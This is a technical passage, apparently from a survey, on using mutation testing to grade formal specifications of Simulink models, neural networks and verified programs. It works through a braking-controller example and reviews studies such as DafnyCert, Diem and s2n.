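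Bartocci and colleagues made 60 mutants of the transmission model and 100 of the elevator model by adding noise, flipping signs, offsetting signals and making similar changes. Thirteen of the transmission mutants and 17 of the elevator mutants were equivalent to the originals. All 30 came from an operator that replaces a signal with its absolute value, which changed nothing because the affected signals were never negative.

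Two kinds of test suite were compared. Adaptive random testing spreads its tests evenly over the possible inputs without using the specified property. For each mutant, falsification testing searches for an input that makes the mutant violate that property.

| Model | Tests | Non-equivalent mutants | Killed by any output difference | φ-killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Random | 47 | 47 (100%) | 25 (53.2%) |
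| Transmission | Falsification | 47 | 46 (97.9%) | 27 (57.4%) |
| Elevator | Random | 83 | 74 (89.2%) | 39 (47.0%) |
| Elevator | Falsification | 83 | 70 (84.3%) | 35 (42.2%) |

Each test suite φ-killed only about half of the mutants, even though the ordinary scores suggest that the suites are thorough. Falsification, which searches directly for violations of the property, did slightly better than random testing on the transmission and slightly worse on the elevators.

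Using a search that was given the location of each fault, Bartocci and colleagues found tests that φ-killed all 47 transmission mutants and all 83 elevator mutants. Four tests were enough for the transmission and 12 for the elevators. The low scores therefore came from weaknesses in the test suites, which the method is designed to measure.

Property-based mutation testing leaves a mutant out of the score's denominator if no possible test can φ-kill it, so that a test suite's score isn't lowered by mutants it could not have killed. Bartocci and colleagues call such a mutant φ-trivially different from the original. These mutants include all the equivalent ones and any others whose changed behaviour never violates φ.

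An engineer who grades the property itself must keep mutants that satisfy it but behave differently from the original network, because they may reveal gaps in the property. For example, the maximum network with an output bias of 1 is always wrong, but it satisfies the property that the output is never less than either input. An engineer who applied the rule for grading tests would discard this mutant and keep only those that can violate the property. A perfect verifier would kill all of those, so every specification that kills anything would score 100%.

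In the Simulink study this choice made no difference, because the only φ-trivially different mutants were the 30 equivalent ones. If the results were used to grade the two properties, each would score 100%, provided the original models satisfy both properties on every input, which the tests do not prove. Even that score would not make the properties complete, because a transmission that never let the car move would stay within both speed limits.

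### Mutants from random training

A post-training mutant has fixed weights, so the definition of a kill applies to it directly. A pre-training mutation is harder to judge because of the randomness in training.

Other systems with random behaviour pose a similar problem. Fellner, Tabaei Befrouei and Weissenbacher (2019), in *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties*, distinguish mutants that a test can potentially kill from those it can definitely kill. Their example is a drinks machine that serves coffee or tea at random and has a tank that holds water for two drinks. If a faulty version refills the tank with water for only one drink, a test that refills the tank and requests two drinks will definitely kill it, because the second request must fail. If the faulty version refills the tank with water for one or two drinks at random, the same test can only potentially kill it. A version that always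 serves coffee counts as equivalent to the original, since the original could also serve coffee every time.

For neural networks, Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella proposed the statistical definition of killing that Humbatova and colleagues adopted in DeepCrime. A mutant is killed if the difference in accuracy between the 20 trained originals and the 20 trained mutants meets two conditions. The p-value must be below 0.05, which means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the mutation had no effect. The effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, must be at least 0.5. This second condition excludes differences that are real but small compared with the normal variation between training runs.

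DeepCrime also needs a substitute for the number of non-equivalent mutants, which nobody can determine exactly, so it uses the mutants that the training data can kill. For example, the training data might kill mutants made by deleting at least 5% of the training examples, while the test data kills only those made by deleting 25% or more. On a scale that goes up to 99%, the test data covers 74 of the 94 percentage points that the training data covers, for a mutation score of 0.79.

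Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used fewer runs and a different test in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*. They injected faults into seven transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They fine-tuned each original and its mutants with the same five random seeds, which gave five paired differences in performance for each mutant. There are 32 ways to give these differences plus or minus signs, and the p-value is the fraction of them whose total is at least as bad as the observed one. If the mutant did worse with every seed, only the observed combination qualifies, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. If it did better with even one seed, at least two combinations qualify, so the p-value is at least 0.0625. With a threshold of 0.05, a kill therefore requires worse performance with all five seeds.

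This rule killed 1,598 of 1,955 encoder mutants (81.7%) and 1,180 of 2,141 decoder mutants (55.1%). The study used the encoders to classify text, while the decoders predict the next word. Checking the mutants took 40,960 fine-tuning runs, even with only five seeds. Jahan and colleagues discarded the survivors because they wanted reliable examples of faulty networks to train a diagnostic tool. Someone grading a specification would examine the survivors instead.

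Both statistical rules measure average performance on data, so their verdicts can differ from a specification's. Suppose an engineer trains a road-sign classifier with five seeds, then repeats the training with each of two mutations. Mutation A deletes some of the training data, and mutation B mislabels some stop signs. The specification requires the classifier to label every image within a small distance of one reference photograph as "stop sign". The numbers below are invented, and the verdicts are those of a correct verifier.

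| Seed | Original | Mutation A | Mutation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5%, satisfied | 96.4%, satisfied | 96.7%, violated |
| 2 | 97.5%, satisfied | 97.4%, satisfied | 97.3%, violated |
| 3 | 96.8%, satisfied | 96.7%, satisfied | 96.9%, violated |
| 4 | 97.2%, satisfied | 97.1%, satisfied | 97.1%, satisfied |
| 5 | 97.0%, satisfied | 96.9%, satisfied | 97.0%, violated |
| Average accuracy | 97.0% | 96.9% | 97.0% |

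Mutation A lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with every seed, so it counts as killed under the rule that Jahan and colleagues used. Cohen's d is only about 0.26, so the mutation would fail DeepCrime's effect-size condition. The specification kills none of the five networks. Mutation B leaves average accuracy unchanged, so neither statistical rule detects it, but the specification kills four of the five networks.

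Whether the specification kills mutation B as a whole depends on what the engineer wants to know. After training, each network's weights are fixed, so chance no longer affects whether it satisfies the requirement. An engineer who wants to know whether the specification can detect bad networks can treat the five networks as separate mutants and count four kills.

Testing whether the wrong labels cause violations again requires accounting for chance. The same paired test, applied to the verdicts, gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, because the pair with no difference can take either sign. This is just above the threshold. Five runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often the violation would occur. Wilson's method, which Humbatova and colleagues use for a similar estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 44% to 95% of retrained networks.

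The engineer also has to check the original networks in the same way. If the unmutated training program sometimes produced a network that violated the requirement, one violation after a mutation would be little evidence that the mutation caused it. The engineer would have to exclude any pair of original and mutant networks in which the original failed, and train more pairs to replace it.

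## What a surviving mutant shows

A mutant can satisfy a specification because it is equivalent to the original, because it behaves differently but acceptably, or because the specification allows unacceptable behaviour. Only the last case reveals a gap. The verifier returns "unsat" in all three, so the engineer has to determine which case applies.

### A braking controller with five mutants

Consider an invented network that decides how hard a car should brake for an obstacle. Its input d is the distance to the obstacle in tens of metres, from 0 to 10. Its output is the braking force as a share of the maximum, and the car treats anything above 1 as full braking. The network has two hidden units:

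N(d) = ReLU(1 − 0.2d) + 0.5·ReLU(0.1d − 2)

The second unit's sum never rises above −1 on this range, so it always outputs zero. The first unit gives full braking at distance 0, 0.8 at 10 metres, 0.4 at 30 metres and no braking from 50 metres onwards. The specification has a single property, φ1, which requires an output of at least 0.7 when d is between 0 and 1. The original satisfies it, because its lowest output there is 0.8.

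| Mutant | Change | Lowest output for d from 0 to 1 | Verdict under φ1 | Behaviour compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First unit's weight from −0.2 to −0.4 | 0.6 | Killed | 0.2 instead of 0.6 at d = 2 |
| B | First unit's bias from 1 to 1.5 | 1.3 | Survives | 0.3 instead of 0 at d = 6 |
| C | First unit's bias from 1 to 0.95 | 0.75 | Survives | At most 0.05 lower |
| D | First unit's weight from −0.2 to −0.29 | 0.71 | Survives | 0.13 instead of 0.4 at d = 3 |
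| E | Second unit's outgoing weight from 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | Survives | Identical |

Mutant E is equivalent to the original, because multiplying zero by 5 instead of 0.5 changes nothing. φ1 kills one of the remaining four mutants, so the mutation score is 1/4.

A witness is an input on which a surviving mutant and the original give different outputs. B, C and D all have witnesses, but somebody who knows what the car is for has to decide whether the differences matter. B brakes at almost a third of full force for an obstacle 60 metres away, which could surprise the driver behind. D hardly brakes for an obstacle 30 metres away. C's braking is so close to the original's that a passenger would probably not notice the difference.

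The choice of witness affects this judgement. At d = 0.1, D outputs 0.971 and the original outputs 0.98, a difference that looks harmless. The largest difference is at about d = 3.45, where the original brakes at 0.31 and D does not brake at all. The engineer should therefore look for the input where the outputs differ most.

To rule out B, the engineer can add a property φ2, which requires an output of at most 0.1 when d is between 6 and 10. This raises the score to 2/4. D still survives, because it doesn't brake at those distances either. If the engineer declares C acceptable and excludes it, the score becomes 2/3. Excluding survivors always raises the score if at least one mutant has been killed, so anyone who publishes such a score should also say which mutants they excluded and why.

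### Strong, weak, vacuous and infeasible specifications

The surviving mutants B, C and D all exist because φ1 allows many outputs. *DafnyCert* makes this idea precise for specifications of Dafny programs. The conditions P and Q are the ones used earlier for networks, except that Q may also mention the input. The allowed outputs at an input are all the outputs for which Q holds. This gives four definitions:

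- A specification is strong if P holds for at least one input and every such input has exactly one allowed output.
- It is weak if some input that meets P has more than one allowed output.
- It is vacuous if no input meets P.
- It is infeasible if some input that meets P has no allowed output.

For the braking network, a specification that requires the output to equal max(0, 1 − 0.2d) at every distance d is strong. φ1 is weak, since at d = 1 it allows any output of at least 0.7. If a typo changed its condition to "d is at least 1 and at most 0", φ1 would be vacuous and every mutant would survive. A specification that requires an output of at least 0.7 for d from 0 to 1 and at most 0.1 for d from 1 to 10 is infeasible, because no output meets both requirements at d = 1.

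Once a verifier has proved that the original network satisfies the specification, the specification can't be infeasible, because it allows the original's outputs. It could still be vacuous. The definition of infeasible also misses some specifications that no ReLU network can satisfy. If the last example applied its limit of 0.1 only to distances greater than 1, every distance would have an allowed output, but no ReLU network could satisfy the specification because its output can't jump from 0.7 to 0.1 at a single point.

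The role of P also differs between programs and networks. Dafny rejects code that might call a method with an input outside P, but nothing stops a network from receiving inputs outside the region that a property describes. Suppose a property requires the class "dog" for every image within a small distance of one photograph. The property is strong if only those images count, because it allows a single class, but weak if every image the camera might produce counts, because it allows any class for the rest. The second reading is more useful for a network, so P should describe the whole range on which the network will operate, which is 0 to 10 in the braking example.

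One of DafnyCert's examples of a weak specification is for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a mutant that always returns 0 satisfies it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, so this input is a witness that the mutant and the original differ. To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert uses the verifier to check that any two outputs the specification allows for the same input are equal.

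Engineers rarely need proof that a network property is weak, because almost all such properties are weak by design. A strong specification taken from one network would normally reject even a copy retrained with the same code. Reading φ1 is also enough to see that it is weak. The mutants are still useful because they show specific behaviour that the property allows, which a person can then judge.

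Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023) apply mutation to formal models of software in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*. Their distinction between a specification's soundness and its strength helps with this judgement. A specification is sound if it requires only what the real system should do, and strong to the extent that it forbids undesired behaviour. Strength in this sense comes in degrees and depends on what people want from the system, whereas DafnyCert's definition depends only on the specification itself.

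A specification can be strong in DafnyCert's sense without being sound, or the reverse. The exact formula for the braking network is strong, but it also kills mutant C. If C's behaviour is acceptable, the formula demands more than the car needs and is unsound. φ1 and φ2 together are sound but allow D. A specification that forbade braking at any distance would be strong in DafnyCert's sense but useless in a car. DafnyCert acknowledges that a specification that allows only one behaviour may allow the wrong one.

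Cordy and colleagues also point out that two models can differ in detail and both still do what people want. They suggest treating a mutant as equivalent if it differs only in details that the specification should leave open, which would justify leaving out C. The engineer would still need to decide which differences count as details. A difference of 0.05 in braking force may be one, but it is less clear whether 0.1 is.

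### How much existing specifications cover

A specification can be weak because it allows too many outputs, as φ1 does at d = 1, or because it leaves the output unconstrained for some inputs, as φ1 does at d = 3. Several studies have measured the second problem for neural networks by counting how many recorded or test inputs fall within the region of at least one property, without using mutants.

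The lowest figure is for local robustness. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between two images of handwritten digits as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest distance permitted in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. Any two images of the same digit were much further apart than that, so the neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. Even if a verifier proved the network robust around every training image, the proofs would not apply to a new image. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) compares this way of specifying a network to extreme overfitting, in which a model fits its examples too closely to be useful elsewhere.

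Geng and colleagues proposed specifying a digit by which neurons are active in the network. They recorded which neurons were active for at least 99% of the training images of a digit and which were inactive for at least 99%. These two lists form an activation pattern. The property for the digit 1 requires every input that produces its pattern to be classified as 1. A verifier proved this property for the entire input space, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) matched the pattern. A looser pattern, which used only neurons that behaved the same way for all training images, matched 1,124 of them, but the verifier found inputs that matched this pattern and were classified differently.

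In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) generated specifications for networks that manage computer systems from the older algorithms those networks replace. They considered two networks, one that picks the resolution of streamed video and one that controls how fast a computer sends data. For each task, they recorded the decisions of two well-established algorithms and checked which of the recorded situations each specification covered.

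The specifications from the 2023 verification competition covered none of these situations. An earlier set that experts wrote by hand covered 0.1% to 9%, depending on the algorithm and the data. The generated specifications covered 59% to 97%. The comparison with the handwritten set is approximate because the experts described behaviour over time, and Chaudhary and colleagues had to convert the experts' rules into rules about single decisions.

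This wider coverage doesn't make the specifications strong. The video network chooses among six bit rates (amounts of data per second of video). One generated property allows only the two lowest bit rates when the player has between 4 and 5 seconds of video in reserve and recent downloads were slow. Another forbids only the lowest bit rate when the reserve is between 10.9 and 12.3 seconds and download times lie within certain ranges, so a mutant could switch from the second-lowest to the highest in those conditions and survive.

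Higher coverage can also make a specification less sound. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared hand-written and generated specifications for a network that predicts the speed of a wireless connection from its four previous speeds. The hand-written specifications covered cases where the speed had been rising, falling or stable. AutoSpec used a decision tree to split the inputs into boxes and wrote a property for each box. The test data recorded the actual speed in 791,904 cases.

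| Specifications | Covered, and the true speed was allowed | Covered, but the true speed was forbidden | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 294,505 | 34,121 | 463,278 |
| Generated by AutoSpec | 569,134 | 222,587 | 183 |

The hand-written specifications left 58.5% of the cases uncovered. AutoSpec covered almost all of them, but its properties ruled out the true speed in 28% of the cases they covered, compared with 10% for the hand-written ones. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because four past speeds don't fully determine the next one. Even so, a network that predicted every speed correctly would violate many of AutoSpec's properties.

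Jin and colleagues also tried a task with 78 inputs (detecting intruders in a computer network) and one with 4,096 inputs (directing a 5G radio beam). Human experts could not write any specifications for either task.

A mutant that misbehaves only on inputs the specification doesn't cover will survive, however strict the properties are for covered inputs. With hand-written specifications like these, many survivors will probably share this cause, so examining each one separately would add little.

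### When two networks are equivalent

Before judging a survivor, the engineer has to check whether it is equivalent to the original. Only survivors need this check. When a specification kills a mutant, the counterexample is an input on which the original meets Q and the mutant doesn't, so their outputs differ.

Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so comparing weights is not enough. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the next layer's inputs with the same total. A layer of n units has n! orderings, so the three hidden units of Bollig's maximum network have six. The neuron switch operator described earlier exchanges only the outgoing connections, so it normally changes the function.

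Rescaling a ReLU unit can also leave the function unchanged. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c gives the same output. In the braking network, ReLU(1 − 0.2d) equals 0.5·ReLU(2 − 0.4d). Mutant A also has a weight of −0.4, but its output differs because nothing else changes to compensate.

Mutant E is equivalent for another reason. It changes the second unit, which is inactive at every permitted distance. The equivalence depends on the input range. At d = 30, far outside the range, that unit would be active, and E would output 5 instead of 0.5.

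Whether a computer can settle the question quickly depends on the depth of the network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, study whether two ReLU networks give the same output on every possible input. They join the two into one network that computes the difference between their outputs. With one hidden layer, a fast algorithm can determine whether this difference has any bends. If it has none, the networks are equal as long as the difference is zero at n + 1 suitably chosen points, where n is the number of inputs.

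For networks with two or more hidden layers, deciding whether two of them compute the same function is coNP-complete. Stargalla and colleagues show this by turning a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. A fast method for comparing any two networks would therefore also quickly decide whether such a formula can be made true, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. A single input on which two networks give different outputs is enough to show that they differ, but proving that no such input exists may take exponential time. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a similar hardness result for networks with two hidden layers.

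*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a property of a network with one hidden layer is coNP-hard, even if the network has a single output and the property only sets an upper limit on it. For networks with one hidden layer, comparing a mutant with the original can therefore be easier in the worst case than checking the mutant against the specification. However, the fast algorithm compares the networks on all real numbers, so it would report that E differs from the original. An engineer who cares only about distances from 0 to 10 would have to restrict the comparison to that range.

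Exact equality is often a stricter test than the engineer needs. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) considers ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs of two networks to differ by less than ε on every input in a given region. Mutant C is ε-equivalent to the original for ε = 0.06, but D is not. An engineer can also repeat the check with different values of ε to find the largest difference between a survivor and the original, which gives them a good witness to examine. Proving ε-equivalence is also coNP-complete, so the check may time out.

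For classifiers, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) also considers Top-1 equivalence, which requires only that both networks choose the same class for every input. Multiplying all the weights and biases in a classifier's final layer by 0.9 can change every output value, but it never changes which one is largest. The scaled network is Top-1 equivalent to the original but may still fail a strict test for ε-equivalence. Deciding whether any input violates Top-1 equivalence is NP-complete.

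If the comparison times out, the engineer doesn't know whether to count the mutant. In the braking example with φ1 alone, the score would be 1/4 if E is equivalent and 1/5 if it isn't. Mutants on which the specification check itself times out add further uncertainty.

### A classifier that ignores its input

A classifier that gives every image the same class can satisfy local robustness everywhere, depending on how the engineer writes the properties.

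Geng and colleagues' formula requires a network to give inputs near a photograph the same class it gives the photograph itself. If the engineer recomputes that class for each mutant, a classifier that always answers "cat" satisfies the formula near every photograph.

The same weakness affects other relations between outputs. If a specification requires the same decision for two loan applicants who differ only in gender, a network that refuses everyone satisfies it. DafnyCert's definitions don't directly cover such properties, because the outputs allowed at one input depend on what the network outputs at another.

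In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) measured the effect of a similar mistake in tests for an air traffic control simulator, which is an ordinary program. Aircraft waiting to land fly round an oval whose width depends on their speed. One mutation lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% narrower. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed.

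When Canedo replaced the values the test took from the program with fixed ones from published procedures, the share of the 46 mutants it killed rose from 26% to 46%. In the opposite experiment, he made a sound test depend on the program, and it stopped killing 4 of the 19 mutants in that part of the code. He predicted each result before measuring it, but all the evidence comes from one system that he built himself.

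Vacuity checks don't catch this mistake. The simulator's test makes a comparison that could come out false. A robustness property covers many images, and plenty of networks violate it. Neither is vacuous, although each fails to detect an important kind of fault.

An engineer can avoid the problem by setting the required class before making any mutants. The simplest way is to run the original network on each photograph and write the predicted class into the property file. A mutant that always outputs "cat" then violates every property whose recorded class is something else. But if the original network misclassified a photograph, the property requires the wrong class and kills a mutant that classifies the photograph correctly.

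Having a person choose the class avoids that error. The original network then fails the property for any photograph it misclassifies, and the engineer can't use that property to judge mutants until somebody corrects the network. This is inconvenient, but it reveals a fault that the recorded answers would have hidden.

Activation patterns raise the same issue, because they refer to individual neurons. A mutation can change which inputs match the pattern, and so change the region that the property covers. Even an equivalent mutant can violate the property. If a mutation swaps two neurons along with all their weights, every output stays the same, but the pattern now refers to the wrong neurons. To grade such a property, an engineer could use the original network to decide which inputs match, and the mutant only to classify them.

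### Repairing the specification

Once the engineer decides that a survivor behaves unacceptably, the specification needs a new property that the survivor violates. Cordy and colleagues propose to automate this step. Their planned tool would collect examples of how the original and the mutant behave, then generate a formula that the original satisfies and the mutant violates. It would add the formula to the specification and repeat the process until it found no more survivors.

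This procedure treats the original as correct, but the original may be wrong. Suppose the car needs to brake at 0.3 or more on a wet road for an obstacle 40 metres away. The original outputs only 0.2 there, a fault that neither φ1 nor φ2 detects. Another mutant, with a weight of −0.17 in place of −0.2, outputs 0.32 at 40 metres and satisfies both properties.

An automatic repair tool would treat this mutant like any other survivor. It could add a property that requires an output of at most 0.25 at d = 4, because the original satisfies this and the mutant doesn't. The mutation score would rise, but the specification would forbid the braking the car needs. If an engineer later corrected the network, the verifier would reject the correction.

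The extreme version of this repair is a property that requires every output to be within 0.01 of the original's. It would kill A, B, C and D, scoring 4/4, but it would also preserve every mistake the original makes. Cordy and colleagues warn against specifications that capture all the details of an implementation. Canedo points to earlier research that found the same problem in automatically generated tests, which recorded what a program did instead of what it was meant to do.

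Properties that engineers extract from a trained network carry this risk from the start. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that matches their verified pattern for the digit 1. They say the label is wrong, and they may be right if the digit is badly written. But we can't use the pattern to check the label, because the pattern came from the network whose answer is in doubt.

A safer repair uses numbers that don't come from the network. To rule out mutant D, the engineer could calculate from the car's speed and stopping distance that it must brake at 0.3 or more for any obstacle between 20 and 30 metres away. The new property, φ3, would then require an output of at least 0.3 for d from 2 to 3. The original satisfies it with 0.4 at d = 3, C satisfies it with 0.35, and D violates it with 0.13. The score rises to 3/4, or to 3/3 without C, and the property still allows a better controller.

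The older algorithms that Chaudhary and colleagues used are another source outside the network. These algorithms can contain mistakes too, so the team combined two for each task to avoid copying the weaknesses of one into the specification. They also describe the generated properties as guidance, not strict requirements, because a network should sometimes do better than the algorithm it replaces. On test data, one of the two video algorithms broke the generated rules in 13% of the situations those rules covered.

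If the original network violates a property based on an outside source, the engineer has to decide whether the network or the source is wrong. An automatic tool that accepts only properties the original satisfies would discard that property without showing it to anyone, so a real fault might go unnoticed.

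## Studies that graded specifications with mutants

Direct evidence that mutants can expose gaps in a specification comes from programs and formal models of programs. One early example involved IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers verified in Dafny. IronFleet processes each client request exactly once, but its specification doesn't require this. *DafnyCert* describes how researchers switched off the filter for repeated requests with a small handwritten patch, and the faulty system still verified. Later studies used tools to make thousands of such changes.

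### How many mutants the specifications killed

Cordy and colleagues graded two specifications in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order of events, such as "when the water is low, the pump must eventually stop". One has 12 requirements for the controller of a pump that drains a mine, a standard academic example. The other has 17 requirements for ADAPRO, a framework for control software at CERN. ADAPRO's developers had already used model checking, an exhaustive search of a model's possible behaviour, to find important faults that hundreds of hours of testing had missed.

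Cordy and colleagues changed one operator or constant at a time in each model and ran a model checker on the result. The mine-pump specification killed about 61% of the mutants and the ADAPRO specification about 40%.

They also scored each requirement separately. No mine-pump requirement killed more than about 34% of the mutants, so the total of 61% came from requirements that killed different mutants. In ADAPRO, one requirement killed 36%, and the other 16 together added less than four percentage points. Eight of the 17 had identical scores of about 22%. More requirements of the same kind would probably kill few additional mutants.

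Two of the mine-pump requirements killed no mutants. Both require that a pump running while methane is present eventually stops. Cordy and colleagues suggest that such requirements are either trivial or so intricate that only a very different model would violate them. This result doesn't justify deleting them, because methane can explode and the mutation operators may not have produced the fault these requirements guard against.

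The two totals probably make the specifications look weaker than they are. Cordy and colleagues did not mutate print statements, because changing them would not affect behaviour, but this removes only some of the equivalent mutants, and they do not report inspecting the survivors. Also, no temporal-logic requirement can kill a mutant that does only some of what the original can do, like the drinks machine that always serves coffee.

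Amaral and Mendes tested specifications on a much larger scale, with 794 Dafny programs. Most were from a public benchmark, and 51 were from two industrial projects. They took 30 of their mutation tool's 40 operators from mutation tools for other languages. To create the other ten, they read 1,475 apparent bug fixes in Dafny projects and reversed the kinds of correction they found.

The tool produced 118,458 mutants. The specifications killed 76,517, another 30,459 survived, and the rest were invalid or timed out. The average score per program was 82%. The pooled score for all the mutants was lower, at 71.5%, because programs with many mutants tended to score worse.

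Counting equivalent mutants as survivors lowers both figures, but another effect raises them. A Dafny programmer often has to write hints that help the verifier complete its proof, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. If a mutation makes a hint false, Dafny rejects the mutant even if the program still meets the requirements on its output. Ji and Xu point out in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* that such a rejection can hide a gap in the specification.

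### How many survivors revealed a gap

Of the 30,459 survivors, 11,035 were in methods whose specification puts a condition on the result. Amaral and Mendes inspected all 284 such survivors in 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original, and they could not classify 50. The other 77 pointed to a weakness in the specification.

Those 77 mutants revealed only five weaknesses. One weakness accounted for 27 of the mutants. Another accounted for only two, so a smaller set of mutants could easily have missed it.

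Three of the five specifications have the same flaw. Each is for a program that compares two lists. One such program returns the elements the lists have in common. Its specification requires every returned element to be in both lists, but doesn't require the program to return every common element, so a mutant that always returns an empty list verifies. A fourth specification, for inserting a value into a search tree, requires the result to be a valid search tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value. The fifth would accept a sum of common divisors that omits some of them.

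Language models had written four of the five programs for an earlier study, and other researchers had already reported three of the weaknesses. Those reports are good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but they leave only two that mutation testing found first.

Ji and Xu ran the program's existing tests on each surviving mutant to avoid inspecting them all by hand. If a mutant satisfies the specification but fails a test, whoever wrote the test knew about a requirement that the specification leaves out. If the mutant passes tests that exercise the changed behaviour, the gap is probably intentional. If no test exercises that behaviour, a person has to decide whether the gap is intentional.

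The first case study was the Diem Payment Network, a digital-currency system with an extensive formal specification. The code had 404 places where a mutation was possible, and 16 mutants survived. Thirteen of them revealed genuine omissions, which have since been fixed. Eight of these thirteen mutants failed a test, four of them only after the project adopted a more thorough way of running its tests.

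One of these omissions was serious. Diem adds one to an account's sequence number after each transaction so that an attacker can't submit the same transaction again. A mutant that added zero instead still passed verification, though it failed a unit test. Another mutant set a currency's exchange rate to zero, and neither the specification nor the tests caught it. This was harmless because the system no longer used the rate, but the developers added the missing requirement anyway.

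The other three survivors were false alarms. One was equivalent to the original. Each of the other two changed one of a pair of numbers whose product had to be zero, and the product stayed zero.

The second case study was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Ji and Xu obtained 348 survivors and examined 22, of which 21 revealed a gap. They gave priority to mutants that had failed a test, so this 95% rate may not hold for all the survivors. All 15 mutants in the sample that had failed a test revealed a gap.

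In *How Verified (or Tested) is My Code?*, Groce, Ahmed and colleagues encourage developers to examine surviving mutants one at a time, improving the specification as they go. Their example is quicksort, a sorting program. The specification is part of a harness, a short program that supplies every possible array up to a chosen length and checks that each element of the result is at least as large as the one before. The original program passes this check.

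Six of the 81 mutants didn't compile. The number of survivors among the other 75 depended on the maximum length of the array.

| Maximum length | Surviving mutants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71 |
| 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 |

An array with one element is always sorted, so the large number of survivors in the first row is expected. Of the eight survivors in the last row, two replaced the 1 in an endless loop's condition with another non-zero number, which makes no difference. Five changed a comparison in a borderline case and might also be harmless. The eighth deleted half of a swap, so it copied one element over another. It turns (5, 9, 1) into (5, 9, 9), which is in order but has lost the 1. The harness did not check that the result contained the same numbers as the input, so Groce and colleagues added a check that an arbitrarily chosen value occurs equally often before and after sorting.

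A longer array would have hidden this gap. With four elements, the same mutant can also leave the array out of order, for example by turning (5, 9, 1, 2) into (1, 9, 5, 9), so the original harness kills it. Groce and colleagues report that raising the maximum length to four kills exactly one more mutant, after nearly nine hours of checking, and that mutant must be this one. A developer who looked only at the survivors from the longer check would have missed the one mutant that exposed the gap, and the harness would still accept a program that fills every array with zeros.

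### Mutants designed to find gaps

Most mutation operators imitate small programming mistakes, and imitating them may not be the best way to find what a specification fails to constrain. Two members of the DafnyCert team looked at methods for which MutDafny's operators had produced no surviving mutants. They identified what each specification left unconstrained and designed nine new operators to exploit such omissions.

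One operator replaces the whole body of a method with a default result, such as 0 or an empty list. The team tried it on a sample of 491 methods, 431 of which had weak specifications (ones that allowed more than one output for some input). This operator alone exposed 69% of the weak specifications and generated only 0.6% as many mutants as the full set of operators.

The final selection of 12 operators produced 22.7% as many mutants as the full set. On 3,201 methods not used in the selection, these operators yielded a mutant and a witness for 91.6% of the weak specifications.

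The complete dataset had 3,910 methods, of which 3,323 had weak specifications and 587 had strong ones. DafnyCert automatically exposed 3,055 of the weak specifications and proved that 515 of the strong ones were strong. The team settled the remaining 340 with extra work and checked those results with the same validator.

These results contradicted the benchmarks' labels for 638 methods, or 16.3%. Some of the disagreement arose because the larger benchmark gives one label to a whole file, which may contain several methods. But even in files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled "strong" were weak. The larger benchmark's creators had used a language model to write a strong and a weak specification for each task, and each label recorded which of the two the specification was supposed to be.

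Human annotators made the same kind of mistake less often. Of their 218 labels on the smaller benchmark, 20 disagreed with DafnyCert, and in 19 of those cases the annotator had judged a weak specification to be strong. The annotators had read each specification to check whether it captured the task, but they missed behaviour that a mutant could reveal.

DafnyCert also tested how well the mutation score works alone, using the 324 methods for which it had neither a witness nor a proof. Of the 72 strong specifications among them, 61 scored below 100% because equivalent mutants survived. Of the 32 specifications that scored 100%, 21 were weak, because no operator had produced a mutant that could satisfy them. These were the hardest cases in the dataset, so the score would probably work better on a typical specification.

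Ji and Xu tried a different way to find useful mutants in s2n. The code can be mutated in 6,772 places, and verifying it takes tens of minutes, so they couldn't try every combination. They borrowed a method from fuzzing, a kind of testing that keeps the most promising random inputs and modifies them further. Their tool, FAST, keeps a mutant if it removes some of the verifier's error messages or produces new ones, then mutates it again. The search continues until a mutant passes verification.

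Combining changes can reveal gaps that no single change reveals. One function in s2n checks that a block of memory is valid before filling it with zeros. FAST changed an operator in that check, and the verifier rejected the mutant. FAST then also swapped the two branches that follow the check, and the new mutant passed verification, even though the two changes together made the function treat every block as valid.

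Most of the survivors didn't need such a search, however. Of those FAST found in 72 hours, 327 came from one change at one place, 12 from several attempts at one place and 9 from combined changes at different places. Ji and Xu tried all pairs of places in Diem and found nothing new. They expect combined changes to be more useful in larger programs, and the s2n results give this some support.

### Changing the specification instead of the program

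*IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, mutates a program's specification and leaves the program unchanged. It looks for a stricter specification that the program still satisfies. If there is one, the original specification leaves out something the program guarantees, and an engineer can consider whether the omission matters.

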